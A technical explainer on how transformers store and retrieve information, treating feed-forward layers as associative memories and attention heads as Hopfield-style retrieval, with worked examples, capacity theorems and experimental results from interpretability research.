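# Feed-forward layers as associative memory and attention heads as similarity-based retrieval: how transformers store and retrieve information

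## How a transformer layer works, and the claim about its two parts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes its answer by repeating this step, one token at a time. The network has dozens of layers of the same design, each with two parts. Attention heads let each position in the text use information from earlier positions. A feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

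According to a common account of transformers, feed-forward layers store what the model learned in training, and attention heads retrieve information from the prompt by matching similar vectors. In this account, the feed-forward layers act as an associative memory, which returns a value when it receives a cue close to that value's key. The account is popular partly because the formulas for the two parts resemble these operations. Whether trained models work this way is a separate question, and answering it requires the formulas first.

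### One prompt through the model

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, most likely its five words. The model's embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, based on figures in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Looking up the five tokens gives five vectors, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each of length $d$. The model must also mark the order of the tokens. Some models add a position vector at this point, while gpt-oss rotates the queries and keys described below by an angle that depends on position.

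The five vectors start the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer from this angle, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole notation on it. One running vector belongs to each position, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. First come the attention heads, then the feed-forward layer:

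$$x^{\mathrm{mid}} = x + \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathrm{head}(x), \qquad x^{\mathrm{new}} = x^{\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{FF}(x^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

Models also rescale the vector before each part takes it as input, but the formulas here omit this step. The stream is only a running sum, so whatever a layer adds stays in it until a later layer cancels it. For example, the vector at "is" in layer 30 can still contain something that layer 3 added.

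An attention head at position $i$ multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies each vector $x_j$, at that position or earlier, by $W_K$ to get a key. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, a number that grows as the two vectors point more in the same direction, and divides it by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the queries and keys. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies every $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, sums the values in proportion to the weights, and maps the result back to length $d$ with $W_O$:

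$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK match, determines where the head reads, and the product $W_V W_O$, the OV map, determines what it then writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. For example, at the position of "is", a head might put nearly all its weight on "France" and so add the vector $x_4 W_V W_O$ to the stream at "is". The formula doesn't specify what that vector contains. Training sets the numbers in the OV matrix as it sets all the others, so the OV map may pass on what the stream at "France" already holds, or it may itself turn France into Paris.

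The feed-forward layer takes one vector and returns one vector:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V = \sum_{u=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

$K$ and $V$ have $m$ rows each, and one row of $K$ together with the matching row of $V$ makes up a neuron. The layer takes the dot product of $x$ with the neuron's key $k_u$, then applies the function $f$, which turns negative results into zero or close to zero. The result is the coefficient of the neuron's value $v_u$ in the sum. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights, so they are the same for every prompt, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from each prompt. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) warn readers not to confuse the two kinds.

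Most recent models use a gated variant, which Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, write out for the Llama design. In the notation above it becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \bigl(\phi(xG^{\top}) \odot xU^{\top}\bigr)V$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron's coefficient is now the product $\phi(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot u_u)$. Each neuron therefore has two vectors on its input side, and its coefficient can come out strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value. The word "key" fits this design less neatly than it fits the older one; the value side stays as it was.

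Attention moves information between positions, while a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. At "is", the feed-forward layer receives only the vector at "is". Without attention heads, a model would predict the next word from "is" alone, however large its feed-forward layers, so it would complete "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" in the same way. Information never moves from later positions to earlier ones, so the vector at "France" is the same whether the text continues with "is" or "was".

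After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should score near the top. Because the final vector is a sum, the score of "Paris" is also a sum, ignoring the last rescaling. Ferrando and colleagues split this score into one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the embedding of the last token. The split shows which components wrote the answer into the final position, but not where those components got it.

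### Where the parameters are

In the standard design, the queries of all heads in a layer have total length $d$, so $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ each have $d^2$ parameters across all heads. Attention therefore has $4d^2$ parameters, a term that also appears in the computing budget of *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026). The feed-forward layer typically has $4d$ neurons, each with a key and a value of length $d$, so it has $8d^2$ parameters, two thirds of the transformer layer's total. Gating adds a third matrix to the feed-forward layer. With $4d$ neurons, the width that Dong and colleagues use, this raises the feed-forward count to $12d^2$ and its share to three quarters.

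Current open models have moved much further from an even split, mainly because they are mixtures of experts. Such a model replaces each feed-forward layer with a large set of smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, vectors of length 5,120, and 385 gated experts per layer with 2,304 neurons each (DeepSeek, 2026). Each expert has three matrices, so the experts hold $3 \times 5120 \times 2304 \times 385 \times 40$, or about 545 billion, of the 552 billion parameters in the main body of the model. (A separate lookup memory, Engram, adds 196 billion.) For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reports 114.71 billion parameters in feed-forward layers and 0.96 billion in attention, out of 116.83 billion. The attention figure is small partly because the 64 query heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts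 the layer's attention parameters from about 47 million to 27 million.

Each token uses only a fraction of the feed-forward parameters. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the router picks 6 experts per token and one more expert processes every token, so about 9.9 billion of the 16 billion parameters active during generation are feed-forward. In gpt-oss-120b, the figure is about 3.6 billion of 5.1 billion. The feed-forward share of active parameters is therefore close to the two thirds of the standard design.

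These counts show where a model has room to store facts, but they are weak evidence of where it stores them, since it could hold its facts in a small part of its weights and use the rest for something else.

### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "Paris" is using knowledge in the weights, which is information it learned in training. If a model continues "Lena has a cat named Biscuit. Every morning Lena feeds her cat" with "Biscuit", it is using in-context information, which is available only because the prompt supplies it. Training cannot have taught the model about this cat. The distinction applies to pieces of information rather than whole prompts, because continuing the sentence about the cat also requires English grammar, which is stored in the weights. The two sources can also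 conflict, as when a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon.

They also differ physically. In-context information is stored in the keys and values the model keeps for earlier tokens while processing a text, and is lost when they are discarded. DeepSeek has reduced the long-range part of this store to 890 bytes per token, so a million-token prompt takes up a little under a gigabyte.

Most experiments on knowledge in a model's weights define a fact narrowly, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the researcher checks whether the model ranks the object first. Triples make experiments easier to control, because the researcher can change one element and keep the others. But they leave out much of what a model learns, from grammar to passages it can recite word for word, and results about triples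 may not apply to those.

Researchers in this area often use two kinds of intervention. In ablation, they switch off a component's output, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, and run the model again. The fall in the probability of "Paris" measures how much this answer depended on the component.

In activation patching, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its internal activations, and then runs it on another prompt with one activation replaced by the corresponding saved one. If inserting a vector from a prompt about France into a run on a prompt about Japan changes the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", that vector carried information that caused the change.

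Neither method finds storage directly. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to memorise random sequences of bits. When they held the attention weights at zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences at all. This result is compatible with their view that the feed-forward layer stores the memories, since that layer cannot retrieve a memory if it never receives the cue. The failure therefore does not prove that attention stores the sequences.

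### The three claims

The idea that feed-forward layers store information is usually traced to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Geva and colleagues. They credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues with pointing out the formal resemblance between these layers and key-value memories a year earlier, and they examined what individual neurons store. For the attention half of the account, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the fundamental action of a head is to move information from one position to another. Later papers report the account as background. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) says in three sentences that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, that the middle ones hold most factual knowledge, and that attention layers propagate and retrieve what is stored.

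Other papers state the claim more cautiously. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as moving information between positions and feed-forward layers as refining it within one position, which does not require the feed-forward layers to be a memory. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites the same findings on storage but uses them to form a hypothesis to test, and does not assign knowledge strictly to one place. Jia and colleagues list two rival hypotheses, one that feed-forward layers encode knowledge and one that attention matters more for storing it.

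Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one, though each can be true or false separately. The storage claim is that feed-forward layers store associations learned in training. The matching claim is that attention heads use similarity to select what they read. The exclusivity claim is that neither performs the other's function.

Nguyen and colleagues, who write of a "functional division of labor", tested the storage claim on their smallest design, which has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network of three steps instead of the usual two. They trained it on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, a few of them frequent and most of them rare. After 40,000 training steps they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and after another 40,000 the models had learned the new sequences and lost the old. The researchers then restored the feed-forward weights saved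 just before the switch, kept the newer attention weights, and tested the old sequences without further training. Accuracy rose above chance. Had it stayed at chance, the storage claim would have failed in about the simplest setting one can build for it. The result is still only modest support, because above chance is a long way from full recall, and random bits, unlike facts, have no subjects or relations. In a full-sized language model, it would count against the claim if the model still answered "Paris" after researchers overwrote the feed-forward weights that supposedly hold (France, capital, Paris).

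Every attention head weights positions by the dot product of a query and a key, so the claim that heads select by similarity is true by definition if similarity means a high dot product. But the score compares $x_i W_Q$ with $x_j W_K$, and since $W_Q$ and $W_K are different matrices, two positions with identical vectors may score low and two with very different vectors may score high. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical head that collects adjectives, in which the query comes from a noun and the keys single out adjectives, though the two words aren't similar. The claim is testable only if it means that the match depends on the content at the two positions. Heads that pick out fixed positions regardless of content count against it, and Nguyen and colleagues found such heads in their one-layer models. A model that does just as well with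 attention weights that ignore the text would also count against it.

Dong and colleagues built a model of that kind, which mixes positions in the same random way for every input. They gave it up to 30 pairs of keys and values, followed by one of the keys, and asked for the matching value. It answered correctly 11 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary transformer. But it did slightly better than the ordinary model at adding ten-digit numbers and at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. So looking something up in the prompt seems to need attention that depends on content, while a fair number of other tasks do not.

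One half of the exclusivity claim holds by construction, at least for moving information, because a feed-forward layer has no access to other positions. The other half, that attention heads hold no learned associations, is much weaker. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention heads and no feed-forward layers. In those with a single layer, they could read each head's weights as a table in which an earlier token and the present one together raise or lower the score of a third. These models store associations, and they can store them only in attention and the embedding and output matrices. Those two matrices alone can represent some associations, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

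It is still unclear how much attention heads store in an ordinary model, which also has feed-forward layers. A direct test is to freeze one part at its random starting values, train the rest, and see what the model can still memorise. Dong and colleagues trained a small transformer on random pairs with its feed-forward layers frozen, and it learned 19 per cent of them, compared with all of them for the fully trained model and about 0.2 per cent for guessing. This is evidence against the strict claim that only feed-forward layers store information, though the embeddings were also trained and may account for part of the 19 per cent. The work that Jia and colleagues cite for their attention hypothesis is harder to interpret as evidence of storage. Much of it steers heads, for example to make a model more truthful or to make it rely on memorised facts instead of the prompt, but steering a head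 can change how the model uses a fact stored elsewhere. A single head whose OV map turns France into Paris would refute the strict claim, but testing the milder claim that feed-forward layers do most of the storing requires measuring how much each part stores.

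## The mathematics of associative memory in both kinds of layer

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Kohonen and Anderson each proposed it in 1972 as a model of how networks of neurons might store pairs of patterns, and Hopfield built his better-known network on the same idea ten years later. To store the pairs, take each value $u_i$ and its key $e_i$ as columns of numbers, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key, and add up the resulting matrices:

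$$W = \sum_i u_i e_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by a cue $q$ then gives

$$Wq = \sum_i (e_i \cdot q)\, u_i$$

so each value comes back in proportion to the dot product of its key with the cue. If all the keys have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the cue $e_1$ returns exactly $u_1$, because every other dot product is zero. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such keys, and a memory that holds more than $d$ pairs must use keys that overlap.

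### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose the vectors have only two entries and the memory holds two facts, the capitals of France and Japan. Let the keys be (1, 0) for France and (0.6, 0.8) for Japan, both of length one, and the values (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Tokyo. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

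The cue for France returns (1, 0.6), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo. The 0.6 is crosstalk, the error that overlap between stored keys adds to a recalled value, and here it equals the dot product of the two keys. The cue for Japan returns (0.6, 1). If only the highest-scoring answer matters, both recalls are correct despite the crosstalk, and this tolerance for error strongly affects how much a memory can hold.

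Some of this crosstalk comes from the crude storage method. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns exactly Paris for France and exactly Tokyo for Japan. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, recalls his 1975 result that the pseudoinverse of the keys gives the linear map with the smallest squared error. For these two keys, that map is the matrix above. The pseudoinverse removes all crosstalk as long as no key is a linear combination of the others, so it too is limited to $d$ keys.

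An attention head without its softmax builds the same kind of matrix from the prompt, adding one product of value and key for every token. According to *Hybrid Associative Memories* (Lufkin, Figliolia and colleagues, 2026), recall starts to degrade rapidly when the number of tokens is on the order of $d_h$, the length of the keys, which is often 64 or 128. The paper also describes a common remedy, the delta rule, which subtracts what the matrix already returns for a new key before writing the new value. In the example, storing France first and then Japan by this rule makes the recall for Japan exact, but the correction damages the recall for France, which becomes (0.64, 0.6).

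### Reading the store with a threshold or a softmax

A memory that keeps its keys and values separately, instead of adding them into one matrix, can process each dot product before it sums the values:

$$\mathrm{out}(q) = \sum_i \kappa(k_i, q)\, v_i$$

The kernel $\kappa$ turns a key and a cue into a weight. If $\kappa$ is the dot product, the result is the linear memory again.

A feed-forward layer can use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the two facts, ReLU alone changes nothing because both dot products, 1 and 0.6, are positive. If the layer first subtracts a threshold of 0.6, the weights for France become 0.4 for Paris and 0 for Tokyo, which removes the crosstalk. Many feed-forward layers have a bias term that supplies such a threshold. A layer without one can get the same effect if one entry of its input is constant.

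An attention head multiplies the dot products by a number that sets how sharp the match is, then applies a softmax. At sharpness 1, Paris gets a weight of 0.60 and Tokyo 0.40, which is slightly worse than the linear memory, where Paris has 0.625 of the total. At sharpness 10, Paris gets 0.98. The sharpness depends on the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ in the attention formula and on the lengths of the queries and keys, so training can sharpen a head by making those vectors longer.

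| Kernel | Weights for the cue France, (1, 0): Paris, Tokyo | Weights for an unrelated cue, (0, −1): Paris, Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1, 0.6 | 0, −0.8 |
| ReLU with threshold 0.6 | 0.4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Softmax, sharpness 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| Softmax, sharpness 10 | 0.98, 0.02 | over 0.999, under 0.001 |

The last column shows the effect of normalisation. The cue (0, −1) resembles neither country, and the feed-forward layer returns nothing for it. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the attention head returns Paris with near certainty, only because Japan's key is an even worse match. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats normalisation mainly as a way to keep training stable, because many variants of linear attention do well when a simple rescaling of each head's output replaces it. That may be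 right about training, but it leaves out this difference in behaviour.

Otherwise the two layers perform the same kind of lookup, though the feed-forward layer takes its keys and values from the weights and the attention layer takes them from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues point out that in principle any design for one layer would work in the other, and in 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a transformer that merges the two. Poggio reports a test on small image classifiers that replaced both layers with the same kind of unit, a memory that weights values by the distance between cue and key. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on three standard image sets, for example from 75.6 to 75.1 per cent on the easiest. This shows that one operation can replace both layers in such a network with little loss of accuracy, but it does not show what either layer in an ordinary transformer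 has learned.

Poggio's unit also helps clarify when a dot product measures similarity. The squared distance between a query and a key is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. If all keys have the same length, the lengths cancel in the softmax, and the head weights positions exactly by how close their keys are to the query. If the lengths differ, a long key can get a higher score than a closer one. In both cases, the head compares the query with the key, not the two tokens themselves.

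### Dense associative memories

Hopfield's network of 1982 stores patterns of +1 and −1 and restores a damaged copy to the original. Every pattern serves as its own value. The network multiplies the damaged pattern by the matrix $W$, keeps only the signs, and repeats until nothing changes. It moves downhill in an energy

$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu} F(\xi_\mu \cdot s), \qquad F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2,$$

where $s$ is the current state and the $\xi_\mu$ are the stored patterns. Ideally the low points of the energy lie at those patterns. With random patterns, *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) gives the limit as about $0.14d$, so a network of 100 neurons holds about 14.

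Krotov and Hopfield, in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), replaced the square with a higher power, $F(x) = x^n$. A stored pattern then pulls on the state in proportion to its overlap with the state raised to the power $n-1$. With the overlaps of 1 and 0.6 from the two facts, the wrong pattern has a pull of 0.6 in the ordinary network, where $n = 2$. Its pull falls to 0.36 with $n = 3$ and to 0.08 with $n = 6$. The capacity grows in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$ instead of $d$. Their simulations for $n = 3$ closely followed the predicted curve. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proved the claim and also analyzed the exponential function, for which the capacity is exponential in the number of neurons.

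Krotov and Hopfield also tried powers that are set to zero for negative overlaps. At $n = 2$, the pull is then zero for negative overlaps and equal to the overlap for positive ones, which is the ReLU. So this family of memories ranges from an ordinary feed-forward layer at the weak end to the exponential inside the softmax at the strong end.

The exponential figures describe how the number of stored patterns grows with dimension, not with the number of parameters. The memory still keeps each pattern in its own row, which in attention means a row for every earlier token. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) notes that the version Krotov and Hopfield built from standard connections between neurons in 2021 has a capacity at most linear in the number of hidden neurons, and proposes a different code to exceed this limit. *A Capacity-Based Rationale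 for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) similarly distinguishes how much a memory can store from how many dimensions a head needs to pick out the right key.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network with continuous values and an exponential energy has an update rule that is also the formula for attention, as Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proved. Up to a constant, their energy for a state $\xi$ and stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is

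$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi) + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi$$

The first term falls as the state lines up with a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The update that lowers this energy is

$$\xi^{\mathrm{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{softmax}_i(\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi)\; x_i$$

This is attention in which every value equals its key. For it to match a transformer's attention head, the sharpness $\beta$ must be $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, and the network must stop after one update, whereas a Hopfield network normally continues until it settles. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ must also first map the tokens to queries and keys; *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states the direct match only for a single head whose projections leave their inputs unchanged.

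The values need the largest change. In the Hopfield version, each value is computed from the key as $x_i W_V$, so the values come from the product $W_K W_V$. A transformer replaces this product with a free matrix, so its head, unlike the Hopfield network, can match on one property of a token and return another. The head also loses the guarantee that repeated updates converge, because its output no longer lies in the same space as the keys. Poggio objects to tracing attention to the classical Hopfield network because that network has no separate values. He traces it instead to older memories that store pairs. He has a personal interest in this claim, since his own work of the 1970s belongs to that line, but the free value matrix supports his argument.

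One update is enough for retrieval when the stored patterns are well separated. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. They prove that the error after one update shrinks exponentially with the separation times $\beta$. For France the separation is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. At sharpness $\beta = 10$, Tokyo's weight relative to Paris's is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

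When patterns lie close together, the network settles on an average of them instead. For example, if it stores the keys for France and Japan as patterns, repeated updates starting from either key end halfway between them at any sharpness up to 5. Above 5, the network has a separate resting point near each key. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish between averaging over all the patterns, averaging over a cluster of them, and retrieving a single pattern. The same formula produces all three, so an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the prompt is still mathematically a Hopfield network, even though it returns an average rather than a single pattern.

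Their theorem also gives a storage capacity that grows exponentially with dimension, but it guarantees few patterns at moderate sizes. In 75 dimensions, with one of their example settings and a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, it guarantees storage of only about 11 random patterns. Doubling the dimensions raises this to about 2,000. The theorem gives a lower bound, so the real capacity may be far higher.

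### Why the two layers use different kernels

Attention uses an exponential kernel and the feed-forward layer uses something close to ReLU, though the exponential is far better at suppressing crosstalk. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the squared length of the crosstalk to that of the correct value, both as they appear in the output. For $N$ stored pairs, keys of length $d_h$ with random entries, and a query that equals one of the keys, they derived approximately

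$$\frac{N}{d_h}\ \text{(dot product)}, \qquad \frac{N}{2d_h}\ \text{(ReLU)}, \qquad \frac{N}{e^{\,2(\sqrt{d_h}-1)}}\ \text{(exponential)}$$

With 1,000 pairs and keys of length 64, the ratios are about 16, 8 and 0.0008. ReLU halves the crosstalk because random keys have a negative dot product with the query about half the time. The exponential kernel reduces it much further because the matching key's dot product is much larger than the rest, and exponentiating widens that gap.

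In a small experiment with a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small, Zhong and colleagues replaced several heads per layer with one head that had longer keys. Attention with a dot-product kernel improved and attention with an exponential kernel got worse, as expected if only the dot-product version had too few dimensions. The formulas assume random keys and a perfect query, but in real text keys cluster, which makes crosstalk worse.

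Zhong and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers use the weaker kernel because their job differs from that of attention. Attention often has to pick out one specific token in the prompt, while a feed-forward layer must compress a whole training corpus into a fixed number of weights. A loose match lets several unrelated facts share the same neurons, which is called superposition, but it makes recall noisier. They present this as a hypothesis, in a text they describe as closer to a blog post than to a formal paper.

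Their evidence is an Anthropic experiment with the activation function SoLU, which multiplies the dot product by its exponential and so matches more precisely than ReLU. Neurons in models trained with SoLU responded to fewer unrelated things, and the models did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Both effects fit the hypothesis, but one such experiment is not conclusive, because changing the activation function also affects how well a network trains.

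With $4d$ neurons and random keys, a standard feed-forward layer with ReLU has a ratio of $4d/2d = 2$, so the crosstalk has twice the squared length of the answer. The layer looks like a poor memory by this measure, but a language model only has to give the right token the highest score, which is much easier than reproducing the stored vector.

### How many facts fit

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use the easier requirement, counting an association as stored if the right output scores higher than all others. They give each input token a random key and each output token a random value, all of length one. Their first theorem shows that the linear memory $W = \sum_i u_i e_i^{\top}$ from the start of this section can store $N$ pairs, with $N$ close to $d^2$ apart from powers of $\log N$, as long as no two keys share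 a value. Since $W$ has $d^2$ entries, that is nearly one association per parameter.

The proof relies on crosstalk between stored pairs partly cancelling. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other pairs adds the product of two random dot products, one between keys and one between values. Both dot products typically have size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so their product has size about $1/d$ and a random sign. The sum over $N$ pairs therefore has size about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays small until $N$ approaches $d^2$.

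With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 stored pairs, the crosstalk has ten times the squared length of the correct value, so the recalled vector is mostly noise. But this noise adds only about 0.1 to the score of a typical wrong token. There are roughly 100 million wrong scores, one for each pair of an input and a wrong output, and the largest should be near 0.6, still below the right answer's score. The logarithms in the theorem account for the need to beat the largest of so many wrong scores.

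The condition that no two keys share a value fails for facts such as people's countries of birth, where many people share a country. When many keys point to the same value, their crosstalk all falls on the same token instead of scattering, and the capacity can drop to about $d$.

The second theorem covers a feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons, which can hold a number of associations close to $md$, again apart from logarithms. To prove it, Nichani and colleagues fill the first matrix with random numbers and build the second so that the whole layer approximates

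$$\sum_{x'} (e_x \cdot e_{x'})^k\; u_{f(x')}$$

where $f(x')$ is the output that belongs to input $x'$. This is a dense associative memory in the sense of Krotov and Hopfield, with a power $k$ that shrinks the overlap between different keys. The full proof needs a more elaborate version of the same idea.

In this construction, every row of the second matrix mixes the values of all $N$ facts, so no single neuron stores a fact, and retrieving one requires summing over many neurons. A layer with one fact per neuron holds $m$ facts and uses $2d$ parameters for each, whereas the distributed version needs only a polylogarithmic number of parameters per fact. So the storage claim can hold for a feed-forward layer as a whole even if no single neuron has an interpretable key and value.

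Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory on a simple task, matching each input to the output with the same number, and measured the largest set each could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. This size grew with $d^2$ for the linear memory and with $md$ for the feed-forward layer, up to a logarithmic factor. No memory can do much better, because storing $N$ independent choices among $M$ outputs takes $N \log_2 M$ bits regardless of how the memory works.

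### All the facts in the heads, or all in the feed-forward layer

A language model must also find the subject and the relation in a text. Nichani and colleagues therefore designed a task in which each prompt places one subject token and one relation token among random noise tokens and ends with a fixed marker. The model must then produce the answer for that pair. Their one-layer transformer has attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer, and they proved that it can reach 100 per cent accuracy in two different ways.

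Their third theorem uses only attention heads. Each head is assigned its own set of subject and relation tokens, and its QK match makes the end marker attend to those tokens and ignore the noise. Its OV map is a linear associative memory. For a subject, it writes the sum of all answers for that subject, so "France" yields Paris, the French president and so on. For a relation, it writes the sum of all answers to that relation, so "capital" yields Paris, Tokyo and so on. When the outputs are summed at the last position, Paris scores highest because it has been added twice and every other answer at most once.

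The fourth theorem puts the facts in the feed-forward layer. The heads still find the subject and relation, but they copy the two vectors unchanged to the last position, where the feed-forward layer maps their sum to the answer. This is close to the common account of transformers. Up to logarithmic factors, the construction requires $md$ to be about the number of facts and $m$ to be at least the largest number of facts that share an answer.

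For some sets of facts, the attention-only construction needs many more parameters than the feed-forward one. Write $S$ for the number of subjects, $R$ for the number of relations and $D$ for the largest number of different answers to one relation. Apart from logarithms, the attention-only construction requires vectors of length at least $\max(R, D)$ and heads whose combined length is at least $S + R$. If there are at least as many relations as answers per relation, this can come to about one parameter per fact. But for 200 countries with two relations, capital and president, and 200 different answers to each, the two minimum lengths multiply to about 40,000 parameters for only 400 facts. The feed-forward construction avoids this because its input already combines the subject with the relation. The theorem doesn't rule out storing such facts in attention with fewer parameters.

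Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on random facts, with as many relations as subjects and eight possible answers per relation. The number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, however these were split between attention and feed-forward layers. When they varied the size of each part separately on a fixed set of 1,024 facts, models with small feed-forward layers still reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy if they had enough attention parameters. Larger feed-forward layers could likewise make up for smaller attention layers, but attention always needed a minimum size to filter out the noise.

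This is strong evidence against the strict exclusivity claim, at least for small models, because attention heads can hold facts and learn to do so under gradient descent, the standard training method. It also fits the result by Dong and colleagues that a transformer with frozen feed-forward layers still learned some random pairs. This evidence doesn't show how a model with spare capacity in both attention and feed-forward layers divides facts between them. The choice of eight answers also favours attention, since the construction is efficient when relations outnumber answers.

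Nichani and colleagues analysed training mathematically only for a much simpler model, with a single attention head, no softmax, no feed-forward layer and keys at right angles. Training converges to perfect recall, but when subjects greatly outnumber relations, it first passes through a stage in which the model's output depends on the relation and not on the subject. Given a query for the capital of France, for example, the model outputs a random capital, which they compare to hallucination. They saw the same stage in a head with softmax and random embeddings, and also with only 16 subjects and four relations, although the theorem would require 128 subjects. Because the model has no feed-forward layer, the analysis cannot be used to predict which part of a transformer would learn the facts first.

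### A feed-forward layer written down by formula

The powers of logarithms in these theorems can be large. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, improve on the theoretical bound by eleven powers of $\log F$, where $F$ is the number of facts, a factor in the trillions for a million facts. In their experiments the difference is much smaller: the older construction needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best of theirs for the same number of facts. ("Hebbian" refers to memories that add up products of values and keys, as $W$ does.)

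Their basic construction is a gated feed-forward layer without an activation function:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

$A$ and $G$ are random, and $B$ is the sum, over all facts, of each fact's value times the layer's hidden activations for its key. The resulting layer approximates a memory whose kernel is the square of the dot product. For the two facts, this kernel would reduce the crosstalk from 0.6 to 0.36.

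Garcia and colleagues track the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. With random keys and values it is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. Keeping this above zero takes a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$, which matches the theoretical minimum if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. Real embeddings are not random but crowd into certain directions, and the formula then acquires penalty factors for crowded keys, crowded values and errors that reinforce each other. The factors enter the parameter count squared, so a combined penalty of 3 means nine times as many parameters.

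A feed-forward layer on its own can recall facts with a margin barely above zero, but inside a transformer it needs a larger margin because the cue from attention is imperfect. To test this, Garcia and colleagues trained attention on a task with one key among irrelevant tokens, froze it, and inserted separately trained feed-forward layers of increasing width. Each layer stored all the facts as soon as its margin became positive, but the combined model answered reliably only with wider layers, whose margins were clearly above zero. More irrelevant tokens in the prompt made the cue noisier. The number of facts a model can use therefore depends on its attention as well as its feed-forward layer.

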